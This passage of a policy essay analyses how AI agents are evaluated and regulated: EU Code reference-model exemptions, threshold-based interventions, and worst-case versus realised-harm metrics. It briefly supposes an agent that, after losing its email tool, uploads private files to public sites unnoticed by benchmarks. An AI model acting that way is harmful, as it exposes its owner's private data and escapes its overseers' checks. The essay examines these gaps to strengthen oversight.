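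The comparison replaces only part of a new assessment. The developer still has to identify risks, run benchmarks and justify the comparison in a report to the EU's AI Office. But the Code exempts similarly safe models from evaluation by independent outsiders, and the developer doesn't have to give such evaluators free access after release. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer also doesn't have to update the report at least every six months or publish a summary of it. These exemptions mostly remove outside scrutiny that could catch mistakes in the developer's comparison.

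The reference model may not have gone through a full assessment either. A model that was on the market before the safety chapter appeared can qualify without one, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A later model must have completed the full process. This requirement seems to stop developers from building long chains of comparisons in which each model scores slightly higher than the last and the negligible increases add up.

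A restriction with a harmful side effect could satisfy all the conditions. Suppose a developer removes a model's email tool, and the model begins uploading private files to public sites. Its benchmark scores would probably stay the same or fall. The condition about known differences would exclude the model only if the developer knew about the new behaviour or could have foreseen it, and she would have little reason to look for it if the scores fell. The Code's examples of changes that call for an updated report include additional tools and more computing power, but not the removal of a tool. A removal could still require an update if it materially undermined the earlier case for the model's safety.

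If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. A mistake about the reference model can therefore affect other models for months after the developer discovers it.

### Responses that never weaken

A converse rule is that a higher estimate of risk must never lead a regulator to respond more weakly. *CENTRY* proves that a policy based on thresholds follows this rule. The regulator ranks interventions from weakest to strongest, divides the risk scale into bands, and gives each band an intervention at least as strong as that of the band below. A higher estimate falls in the same band or a higher one, so the response cannot be weaker. Designers can build this ordering into a policy, but *CENTRY* notes that a policy learned without that requirement might not have it.

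This rule doesn't make the metric monotone, and a regulator can follow it perfectly while using a faulty metric. The rule can also worsen the harm a constraint causes. The office agent could warn its owner only by email or chat, so banning both raised expected harm. A regulator who answers every rise with further restrictions would add a third ban, although lifting one of the first two would bring the harm back down.

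A different problem is that an effective constraint can lower estimated harm enough for the regulator to remove it. Suppose the regulator bans email whenever expected harm exceeds 15. The unrestricted agent's expected harm is 20, so the regulator imposes the ban and expected harm falls to 10. Because the estimate is now below the threshold, the regulator lifts the ban. Expected harm then returns to 20, and the rule requires the ban again. The regulator could avoid this cycle by basing the decision on how much harm the agent would be expected to do without the ban.

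The proof also needs a complete ranking of interventions. Sets of constraints don't automatically provide one, because often neither of two sets contains the other. The regulator could instead choose a sequence in which each step keeps the earlier constraints and adds another, such as cutting network access, then making files read-only, then requiring approval.

### Requiring monotonicity only for pure restrictions

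A middle position is to require monotonicity only where the subset proof guarantees it. Evaluators would not allow the worst-case metric to rise under a pure restriction. They would report realised harm separately and test whether it had risen, but would not require it to stay level or fall.

Requiring monotonicity doesn't make a correct metric less accurate, because the true worst case is already monotonic. Harmful constraints can still be reported. The metric may rise for the filter that interrupts the insurance renewal, because that filter is not a pure restriction. The separate figure for realised harm would show the damage when a ban on emailed attachments leads the agent to use a public site.

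Fault tree analysis offers a precedent for reporting two numbers. Beeson and Andrews separately calculate how much a part's failure and its repair contribute to system failure. Suppose each part independently fails 10% of the time in the system that fails when A and B have failed and C works. C's failure never causes the system to fail, so its failure importance is 0. Its repair importance is $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$, the chance that A and B have both failed. Beeson and Andrews also add the two figures, but a mechanic can't tell from the sum whether to worry about the part breaking or about fixing it.

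The hardest part of the middle position is deciding which restrictions are pure. An owner who wants a lower score has a reason to claim that her restriction is pure, so she should have to prove it. Most instructions, filters and approval steps would fail this test. Even withdrawing a permission can fail it, as when read-only files prevent the agent from repairing a disk fault. The monotonicity requirement would then apply to relatively few constraints, and evaluators would have to test the rest without such a proof.

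The monotonicity requirement should apply to the formula, not to each estimate. If an estimate rises under a pure restriction, the evaluator should publish the higher estimate and look for the cause. A rule that prohibited rising estimates would reward evaluators for searching less thoroughly after adding a restriction.

A restriction may also improve one number and worsen the other. In an earlier example, switching off the office agent's network lowered the worst case from 80 to 50 but raised realised harm from 50 to 200 per 1,000 tasks. A regulator who limited only the worst case would encourage the owner to switch the network off, while limiting only realised harm would encourage her to leave it on. With limits of 60 on the worst case and 100 on realised harm, neither configuration would be acceptable, and the owner would have to find another, such as letting the agent look things up online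 but not send files.

Testing for a rise in realised harm can be much more expensive than checking the worst-case metric. An owner can sometimes establish that a restriction is pure by examining the software, without running the agent, but showing that realised harm has not materially risen can take well over a thousand runs in each configuration. If the rules require only the worst-case metric, many owners will probably report nothing else, and increases in realised harm will go unnoticed. An owner who cannot afford the test should therefore have to report that the effect on realised harm is unknown.
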